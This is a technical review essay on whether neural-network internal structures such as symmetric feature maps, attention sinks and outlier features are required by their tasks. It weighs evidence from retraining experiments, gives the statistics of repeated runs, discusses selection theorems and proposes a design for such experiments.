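| Layers, units and their functions | same | same |
| Connections | 57 before conversion | all between neighbouring layers |
| Starting point | small network that grew | full-sized network with random weights |
| Goal | none fixed in advance | the finished skull |
| Selection | users' preferences | squared error over 65,536 pixels |
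| Length of search | 74 generations | 100,000 steps |

The two networks matched unusually well in performance, because the pixels of the skull image are the whole task and there is no unseen data on which they could differ. So drawing the skull does not require any structure that the trained network lacks. But Kumar and colleagues had no pair of networks that matched in both wiring and performance, because training failed on the evolved wiring, and the network that trained successfully had many connections that the evolved one lacked.

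### Feature maps and weight sweeps

A unit's outputs at all the pixels form an image, called a feature map. The evolved skull network has 24 distinct maps, and the rest are copies. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's maps are irregular patchworks with much fine detail. None of its 12 hidden layers has left-right symmetry, although the final image does.

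Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually distorts the image and breaks its symmetry.

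They call the trained networks' structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. Suppose a network has to compute the absolute value of $x$. A single unit could do this for both sides of the image, or one unit could handle positive values and another negative ones. The outputs would be identical, but with two units, changing the weight on one would alter only one side of the image.

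To check whether the unusual mixture of functions in these networks caused the disorganization, Kumar and colleagues trained networks with only ReLU units, and their maps were also disorganized. They also rotated each layer's maps to the directions of greatest variation, in case the trained network was well organized in a different basis, as with the rotated outliers in transformers. This made the maps only slightly more orderly. When they varied weights along random directions instead of one at a time, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained one became distorted.

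The trained network's asymmetry can't be an artefact of the basis, though the apparent lack of separate units for eyes and mouth could be. A change of basis replaces a layer's maps with weighted sums of them. Any weighted sum of symmetric maps is symmetric, so if even one of the original maps is asymmetric, no reversible change of basis can make them all symmetric.

This also suggests a way to reduce the reliance on visual judgement, which supplies most of the evidence. If $f_k$ is the map of unit $k$, a layer's asymmetry could be measured by

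$$A=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{x,y}\big(f_k(x,y)-f_k(-x,y)\big)^2}{4\sum_k\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)^2}$$

which is 0 if every map is symmetric and 1 if each side is the negative of the other. No rotation of the layer changes it. Kumar and colleagues report no measure of this kind. They published all the weight sweeps, but the ones in the paper are a selection meant to show both networks at their best while remaining representative.

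### Several differences at once

The evolved and trained skull networks differ in much more than the optimizer. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, long before any image looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. The evolved network also grew gradually, and people guided the search. Kumar and colleagues discuss all these factors and say they don't want to imply that gradient descent always produces fractured networks. Their claim is about "conventional SGD", meaning gradient descent on a fixed architecture with a single target.

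The evolved networks do better in the weight sweeps partly because of how people chose them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that Picbreeder favours networks whose perturbations produce varied images that people find compelling. Users saw a network's mutated offspring and continued a lineage only if they liked some of them, so they were selecting for much the same property that a weight sweep tests. The squared error used in gradient training does not measure this property.

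The choice of images adds to the problem. Kumar and colleagues analysed three images (the skull, a butterfly and the apple) out of thousands that users had found interesting. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) also consider the evidence limited because the images came from a human-curated process. Each image also came from an evolved network, so a compact solution was certain to exist, which isn't the case for an arbitrary photograph.

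Woolley and Stanley had already separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the goal. In a variation on biologists' replays of evolution, they reran NEAT but rewarded networks for resembling a finished Picbreeder image. They ran it 20 times per image, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Successful runs | Connections in original | Average connections in successful runs |
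|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley blame the fixed target, because an image's early ancestors rarely resemble it and a search that rewards resemblance discards them. Kumar and colleagues take the larger networks as a hint that evolution towards a target also produces fractured structure. The failures show that NEAT alone does not explain the evolved skull, but the size of the networks is weak evidence about their organization. NEAT could keep adding connections over thousands of generations, and the final networks were of similar size whatever the target. The failed skull networks shown in the paper had 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. Since no run reproduced the skull, the experiment also can't show whether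 a skull evolved as a target would be fractured.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reimplemented Picbreeder, replacing the human users with vision-language models, which process both images and text. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull bred by these models changed smoothly when its network was perturbed, and its representation was less fractured than that of a skull optimized directly by gradient descent. This single example suggests that human selectors may not be necessary, though the models probably learned much of their selection criteria from human data.

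An experimenter could test the role of history more directly by using the skull's ancestors, which are in Picbreeder's records. Gradient descent would train a single network on each ancestor in turn, and then on the skull. If symmetry survived in the hidden layers, the order of the targets would explain at least part of the difference. A control network could learn the same images in random order before the skull.

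### Gradient training with pruning

Do and colleagues kept gradient descent but varied the wiring. They first used the evolved network's wiring, reset its adjustable weights to random values and trained it with Adam. Many of the resulting feature maps were symmetric, though the structure was fragile and never matched the original network's. This suggests that the wiring accounts for part of the contrast. The result differs from that of Kumar and colleagues, whose runs on the evolved wiring failed. Training settings, which Do and colleagues say matter, may explain the difference.

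They then trained a fully connected network and pruned it. Their method compares the feature maps in each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones. It pairs each unit with the one most similar to it, removes one of the two at random if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and trains the network further. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining maps were clearly more symmetric and organized.

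Three standard pruning methods did not produce this organization at similar sizes, so having few weights is not enough to produce it. It is less certain that removing redundant units causes it. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active units, or 0.05 in a layer of 20, so the method can remove units that are far from duplicates. Removing the same number of units at random would be a useful control.

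The organized structure depended strongly on depth. For the skull, it appeared with 12 layers, the depth of the converted evolved network, and disappeared with 11 or 13. The butterfly and apple also had a best depth, with lower scores on either side. Do and colleagues don't report how much results vary between seeds at each depth, so it is hard to tell how sharp the peak is.

Their mathematical explanation doesn't fit the number 12. It assumes that an image consists of $P$ basic parts, which the network combines in pairs, and predicts that the best depth is

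$$L^*=\lceil\log_2(P+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 24 distinct maps in the evolved skull were the parts, the best depth would be 5. A best depth of 12 requires at least 2,048 parts, far more than the pruned network has weights. The paper also argues that nearly all accurate networks of the ideal width and depth are compositional (built from reusable parts), but its own table puts their share at no more than 0.26 percent for three parts.

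The scores are uncertain. Do and colleagues add 0.5 to one weight at a time, redraw the image and ask a vision-language model to compare it with the original. The score is the share of weights for which the object remains recognizable. A weight with no effect would pass, so robustness raises the score as much as meaningful structure does. In the main text, "yes" means that the object survived, but the printed prompt asks for "yes" if the image has changed in a meaningful way. If Do and colleagues counted the "yes" answers to that prompt, a high score would mean the opposite of what they intended.

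### Adam and Muon

Do and colleagues also compared Adam with Muon on the same architecture. Muon reached a lower training loss on the skull, and its pruned network had cleaner feature maps and a higher score. Both improved further when Muon used 20 steps instead of 5 to approximate the matrix $UV^\top$ that determines its update. They conclude that a better fit leads to better structure when the wiring and depth are suitable.

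The comparison shows that the result depends on which gradient-based optimizer trains the network. But because the networks differ in loss, it doesn't show that Muon produces more organized structure at equal loss. Stopping the Muon runs when they reach Adam's final loss would separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of a better fit. A better fit can't be sufficient for organized structure, since the network Kumar and colleagues trained on the skull image reproduced it almost perfectly and was still fractured. In a simpler task, where small networks had to add up stripe patterns, the width and depth that most often led to organized solutions were the same for plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon. Of the three, Muon produced organized solutions most often and Adam least often.

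### Rewarding regular feature maps

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on the 2025 comparison, have since helped develop a way to get more regular networks by gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used Adam to train networks with the evolved butterfly's layered architecture. Adam alone again produced irregular feature maps. Adding a penalty on maps that are hard to compress made the feature maps visibly more regular and left the image nearly identical.

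The penalty comes from a second network, an autoencoder, which in one version squeezes each feature map into two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. If $r_k$ is one of $K$ maps with $n$ pixels each and $\hat r_k$ is its reconstruction, the drawing network minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat r_k-r_k\rVert^2$$

Every map is first rescaled to the same average and spread, so the network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations. In each map, the autoencoder learns only from the quarter of the pixels it reconstructs best. This is meant to stop it from adapting to irregular maps, so that the drawing network has to change instead. The penalty starts at zero and reaches full strength after 5,000 of the 50,000 steps.

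This is the best evidence that gradient descent itself does not cause the irregularity. The network had no human selectors, ancestors or gradual growth, and the same architecture had produced irregular maps without the penalty. Sheppard and colleagues therefore write that open-ended search may not be necessary, although the 2025 paper had hinted that it might be. However, they chose the settings by trial and error, and the penalty directly rewards the regularity they then judged by eye. Regular maps also do not necessarily correspond to separate, reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues warned that the most compressed way to draw a skull might have no separate control for winking or opening the mouth.

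In a second experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers to divide modulo 97 and recorded when accuracy on unseen problems reached 99 percent. Across eight seeds, the median run with the penalty and weight decay needed about one-twelfth as many steps as the median run with weight decay alone. The penalty evidently helps a network generalize sooner, but this doesn't show that an evolved butterfly network would have the same advantage over a trained one.

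### From images to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials, as if it had separate procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered correctly, which they say could mean that it had unified these procedures or that its training data had covered more cases.

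They also suggest that training on many related images might lead a network to a unified solution. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no organized structure even after pruning. But these three objects have few parts in common, so training on many different skulls would be a fairer test.

Wrong answers like GPT-3's can have causes other than fractured structure, and a fractured network can produce perfect outputs, as the gradient-trained skull network does. Testing the hypothesis in language models therefore requires measuring their internal structure, and no evolved language model exists for comparison.

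## What persistence and disappearance each support

The gradient-trained skull network draws its image almost perfectly without the symmetric hidden layers found in the evolved network. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that drawing the skull requires such layers. Even a hundred networks with symmetric layers could not have proved that claim.

What a result refutes or supports depends on the exact claim. "The task requires structure S" means that

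$$\text{for every network } f \text{ in } \mathcal{F}:\quad Q(f)\ge q \;\Rightarrow\; S(f)\ge s$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of networks, such as all transformers with softmax attention. $Q$ measures how well a network performs the task, and $q$ is the lowest acceptable performance. $S(f)$ measures the structure, and $s$ is the threshold for counting it as present. A larger class or a lower $q$ makes the claim stronger, because more networks must then have the structure.

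### What one counterexample refutes

A network that performs well enough without the structure refutes the claim that the structure is required, for every class of networks that includes it. The gated language models show that transformers in general can predict text without attention sinks, but not whether a transformer with softmax and no gate could do so equally well. Changing only the optimizer gives stronger evidence because the architecture stays the same. The OPT model trained with SOAP predicted better than the one trained with AdamW and had far weaker outlier features, so even this specific architecture does not need strong outlier features to predict that well.

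A counterexample also shows only that the structure is not required to perform as well as the counterexample does. Gu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with unnormalized sigmoid attention that had almost no sinks and reached a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for the softmax model. Sinks are therefore not required to reach a loss of 3.10, but they might still be required to reach 3.07.

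A structure that disappears under retraining can still be useful in the original network. Setting four massive activations to zero ruined Llama 2 7B, even though a GPT-2 model with extra learned keys never formed any. The structure may also have helped the original network learn, even if the retrained network learned without it.

One network that performs the task equally well without the structure is enough to show that the structure isn't required, but an experimenter can be wrong about having found one. The structure may have taken a form that the measure misses, or performance may have fallen on something nobody tested. Suppose such errors produce an apparent counterexample 5 percent of the time when the structure is required, and that one appears 90 percent of the time when it isn't. Starting from even odds, an apparent counterexample lowers the probability that the structure is required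 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 percent. If the errors occur 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 25 percent. Using a different measure helps more than retraining with a new seed, which does little to correct such an error because the same measure will probably miss the same thing again.

When the structure disappears and performance falls, the network may have needed the structure, or the change to training may have done harm in some other way. A comparable change that spares the structure helps separate these explanations. For syntactic attention in BERT, the control was to reward the structure instead of suppressing it. The loss rose in both cases, but the grammar score fell only under suppression.

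### How much repeated runs can show

Suppose the structure forms in all 20 of 20 runs that differ only in their seeds. If the true rate of exceptions is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}=0.139$$

Twenty perfect results are compatible with exceptions in up to 13.9 percent of runs. Statisticians often approximate this bound by $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs, and call the approximation the rule of three.

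| Runs, all with the structure | Upper bound on exceptions | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in five modular-addition networks that differed only in their seeds. By this calculation, up to 45 percent of further seeds could still produce a different algorithm.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business statistics textbook, notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. Runs that differ only in their seed meet this requirement, so the bound applies to further runs of the same recipe. It does not apply to runs with a new optimizer, all of which might be exceptions. If an experimenter draws 20 recipes at random from a list, the bound applies to other recipes drawn at random from that list.

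The bound is a pessimistic limit, so it doesn't justify expecting 14 exceptions in the next 100 runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a limit in further calculations can backfire. They compare it with Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior (what the researcher believed beforehand). Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates when no run has produced an exception. After 20 perfect runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected exception rate of 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4 percent. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting all available information into the prior. For retraining, this would include how often similar structures have survived similar changes.

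### Why the choice of variants matters more than their number

Even a structure that forms in every run of a recipe may be an artifact of that recipe. Let $a$ be the chance that an artifact would survive a given change, and assume that a required structure always survives if performance matches. Starting from even odds, persistence raises the probability that the structure is required to

$$P(\text{required}\mid\text{persists})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,a}=\frac{1}{1+a}$$

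If an artifact of the shared training recipe appears with 99 percent of seeds, persistence with one new seed raises the probability that the task requires the structure from 50 to only 50.3 percent. Persistence with 20 new seeds raises it to 55 percent. The runs barely separate the two explanations because each run is almost as likely to produce the structure under either one.

Suppose the experimenter changes the suspected cause, and an artifact would survive this change only 10 percent of the time. If the structure persists, the probability that it is required rises to 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Changing only the seed would take about 230 new seeds to reach the same probability.

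The 10 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. At 50 percent, the same result would raise the probability of necessity only to 67 percent. The calculation also assumes that the suspected cause is the only alternative to necessity, which is often wrong. For instance, outlier features persisted when Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's separate scale for each channel. Applied to that result alone, the calculation would have given necessity a high probability, but other teams later weakened the outliers greatly by changing the optimizer.

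Allowing for causes that nobody has tested gives a more cautious answer. Suppose the structure is required with a probability of 50 percent, an artifact of the suspected cause with 25 percent, and an artifact of something else in the recipe with 25 percent. If it survives a change to the suspected cause, the probability that it is required is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.25\times0.1+0.25}=0.645$$

and most of the remaining probability falls on the untested causes. A second change to the same component would do little to reduce it. Diverse variants are valuable because they test different explanations.

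Changing one part at a time can also fail to remove a structure that has more than one cause. In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 model, kurtosis at the first token stayed above 100 when they replaced only the softmax or only the optimizer, but fell to about 10 when they replaced both. With a threshold of 100, an experimenter would have concluded that the structure persisted after each single change. If a structure survives several separate changes, combining them is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the task requires the structure.

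### Selection theorems

Some researchers try to prove that good performance requires a particular structure. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution or machine learning will select in a broad class of environments. Such a theorem typically assumes some facts about how the agent is built and derives others.

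Coherence theorems, for example, show that an agent's strategy is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single utility function if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Wentworth recounts trying and failing to apply them to financial markets, which led to a different result. An agent with internal state may instead balance several utility functions, so that it can't do better by one without doing worse by another. The failure exposed an assumption that doesn't hold for markets, not an error in the original proofs. Wentworth therefore considers testing a theorem on a real system most useful when the test fails.

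Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more precise result. Their agents receive goals that take up to $n$ steps, and achieve each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for suitable goals can recover an estimate $\hat P$ with

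$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for $n=101$, but for $n=2$ the limit is 0.75, which is too large to be useful. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate goals, its choices give no useful information about these probabilities, even if it is optimal. Whether good performance requires a world model therefore depends on the goals in the task.

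The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. In Nayebi's version (*What Capable Agents Must Know*, 2026), the agent bets on whether a particular next state will follow an action at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, then repeats the action $n$ times. If the state follows with probability $P=0.3$ and $n=100$, a perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 29 and "at most $k$" from 30 onwards. The $k$ at which it switches reveals the probability, so its behaviour must contain that information.

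Nayebi also proves that some tasks require memory. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, the latest observation is the same in both, and the agent must bet for or against the event. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it bets the same way after both and wins half the time on average. The best agent wins 90 percent of the time, so this agent falls short by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 percent. If a tenth of the tests involve such pairs, an agent that confuses all of them has an average shortfall of at least 4.4 percent. Any agent with a smaller shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes the histories in at least some of the pairs.

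These theorems concern information, but most of the structures in retraining experiments are particular ways of storing or using it. Nayebi shows that two agents that perform nearly perfectly must have equivalent memories only if neither keeps distinctions that the tasks don't test. Even then, the memories match only up to relabelling, so two modular-addition networks with different frequencies could count as having the same memory. A theorem of this type also could not show that a language model needs a large value in one channel, because a rotation removes the large value while preserving the information.

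### What a counterexample does to a theorem

If a theorem derives a structure from a set of assumptions, a network without the structure must violate at least one of them. Finding such a network is consistent with the theorem and helps identify what the structure depends on. Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one artificial task, but notes that gated attention and models based on Mamba, an alternative to attention, have no sinks. The theorem does not cover these models.

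A theorem's conclusion can also hold when one of its assumptions is violated. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always observes the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and still proved that the agent contains a model of its environment.

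If a trained network seems to meet every assumption but lacks the structure, its error may still be too high for the theorem to apply. Ran-Milo proves that some level of error is low enough to force a near-total sink, but does not state what that level is. A softmax network with a small error and a weak sink would therefore not contradict the theorem.

Most existing selection theorems concern optimal systems, which training may never find. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth expects the most important future results to concern "broad" optima, where small changes to the parameters do little harm. Such a theorem could explain why a training recipe favours a structure that the task does not require. One retrained network without the structure would not refute that explanation, but a high rate of exceptions might.

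Wentworth conjectures that broad optima tend to be modular, with few interactions between separate parts of the system. One of the arguments for this seems to have the wrong sign. It measures breadth by the determinant of the loss function's second derivatives. For two parameters, this is

$$D=f_{11}f_{22}-f_{12}^2$$

where $f_{12}$ measures their interaction. The argument is that interaction lowers $D$, so the optimum must be broadest without it. But the area in which the loss stays within a fixed distance of its minimum is proportional to $1/\sqrt D$, so a lower $D$ means a broader optimum. If $f_{11}=f_{22}=2$, raising $f_{12}$ from 0 to 1 lowers $D$ from 4 to 3 and enlarges the area by 15 percent. The conjecture has other support, including simulations in which modular systems evolved when their goals varied in a modular way. Those simulations are close to counterfactual retraining, since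 they changed the conditions of selection and checked which structure formed.

### The cases compared

The table gives the most informative change for each structure and the strongest conclusion that the results allow.

| Structure | What changed | Did it persist? | Did performance match? | Strongest conclusion | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in BERT | clipped softmax | no | in perplexity, but not on GLUE | filling in masked words at a fixed text length does not require outliers | clipping acts differently on texts of other lengths |
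| Attention sinks | gate on each head's output | no | yes | predicting text does not require sinks if heads can switch off another way | the gate takes over the sink's function |
| Massive activations | normalization | much smaller | yes, in the 7-billion-parameter models | attention sinks do not require massive activations | the whole residual stream may have shrunk |
| Rescaling | clipping, DynamicTanh, gates | yes, in other forms | yes with suitable gates, disputed without them | rescaling does not require outliers | learning rates differed, and no run blocked every form of rescaling |
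| Outlier features | optimizer | much weaker | yes | the same architecture can predict equally well without strong outlier features | a rotation can hide them |
| Class-selective units | penalty on selectivity | much weaker | yes, at moderate strengths | classifying images does not require the usual selectivity in single units | several units together can be selective |
| Syntactic attention | penalty on attention between linked words | no | no | BERT keeps about 70 percent of its grammatical ability without it | the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general |
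| Induction heads | repeated pairs left out of the loss | few and weak | only on tasks that don't need copying | a model can learn from examples with few, weak induction heads | the new loss discourages repetition |
| Grid cells | target output | rarely | yes, inside the arena | tracking position inside an arena does not require grid cells | accuracy outside the arena may differ |
| Waves in modular addition | seed, architecture and loss | waves usually, the same frequencies rarely | yes | the task does not determine the frequencies | different measures classify the same network differently |
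| Symmetric feature maps | gradient descent instead of evolution | no | yes | drawing the image does not require symmetric hidden layers | the goal, wiring and growth of the networks also differed |

The most common difficulty in interpreting a disappearance is that the structure may have relocated. Sinks, rescaling, outlier features and class selectivity can all take a form that the usual measure misses, so a network may do the same work after the measured structure has gone. The disappearance still shows that the task does not require the structure in its measured form, though the task may require the same function. For example, a gated model predicts text without sinks, but it may still need some way to switch heads off.

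Rescaling and waves are the clearest cases of persistence, and both are broad descriptions that fit many mechanisms. Broad descriptions are more likely to hold after retraining, partly because they rule out less. In modular addition, for example, even a lookup table fits the description "a sum of cosines". Recording both a narrow and a broad description of the same runs shows at what level of detail the networks match.

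### A design that answers most of the confounds

An experimenter should fix the measure, the threshold and the list of variants before training any variant. Fixing the list prevents anyone from adding variants until one gives the desired result. The measure shouldn't depend on arbitrary labels, such as a head's number. Bondarenko and colleagues found similar attention patterns in all their BERT models, but which heads showed them depended on the random initialization. A measure tied to head number 3 would have recorded a disappearance whenever the seed changed. The experimenter also needs several runs of the original recipe to show how much the measure varies when only the seed changes.

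Each variant needs its own tuning. In 2025 experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with and without a gate at two learning rates. At 0.008, perplexity was 1.87 higher without the gate. At 0.004, which suited both models better, it was 0.13 higher. Comparing the models only at the higher rate would have made the gap look 14 times as large.

Poor settings can also make a structure persist. Bondarenko and colleagues varied how far open their gates were at the start of training in a six-layer BERT and a vision transformer. Strong outliers formed as usual when the gates started almost fully open, while gates that started almost closed made the outliers much smaller but the models performed badly. The gates worked well when their average starting factor was between 0.25 and 0.9 in BERT and between 0.1 and 0.5 in the vision transformer. An experimenter who tried only gates that started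 almost fully open might have concluded that gating makes no difference.

A claim that two networks perform equally well needs a margin fixed in advance, because failing to detect a difference is not evidence that they do. Wang's three pairs of runs at 350 million parameters gave an estimated difference in loss with a standard error of 0.0084. That is too imprecise to detect an increase of 0.006, which the Qwen team attributed to clipping outliers at 1,000. If the spread between pairs stayed the same, reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take about 53 pairs.

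A dose series varies the strength of the change while keeping the new component in place. At zero strength, the structure should form as usual. If it then weakens steadily as the strength increases while performance holds, the component's presence alone can't explain the result. If performance falls at the same strength at which the structure disappears, the experiment can't separate the loss of structure from the loss of performance. Another control is to add the same component elsewhere in the network. In Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, gates on the keys and gates on the values each added 25 million parameters. Gates on the keys lowered perplexity only from 6.026 to 6.016, while gates on the values lowered it to 5.820, so the gain depends on where the gate acts, not only on having one.

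To test for relocation, the experimenter should look for the structure at other tokens, in other layers and along other axes, and check whether another component now performs its function. Ablation can help identify such a replacement. For example, if a gate has replaced the attention sink, holding the gate open in the finished model should reduce performance. The next retraining run can then block the replacement as well. If performance still matches the baseline, the function may be unnecessary. If a new replacement appears, that would suggest the network needs the function in some form.

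Finally, the networks need tests unlike their training data. Qiu and colleagues' gated and ungated models scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the change to the positional encoding, the gated model scored 72.9 at that length and the ungated model scored 37.9. The earlier scores had not shown this large difference in how well the models adapted. Fine-tuning on new tasks revealed a similar difference between BERT models, and networks that track position could be tested in a larger arena for the same reason.

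A design with four strengths, three learning rates and five seeds takes 60 runs. But 60 runs of Gu and colleagues' small model would take about a fortieth of the compute of one of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. An experimenter can therefore run the full design in small models and repeat only the most informative comparisons in large ones. These need repeating because effects can change with size. In OPT, for example, the gate reduced the largest activation by a smaller factor at 1.3 billion parameters than at 125 million.
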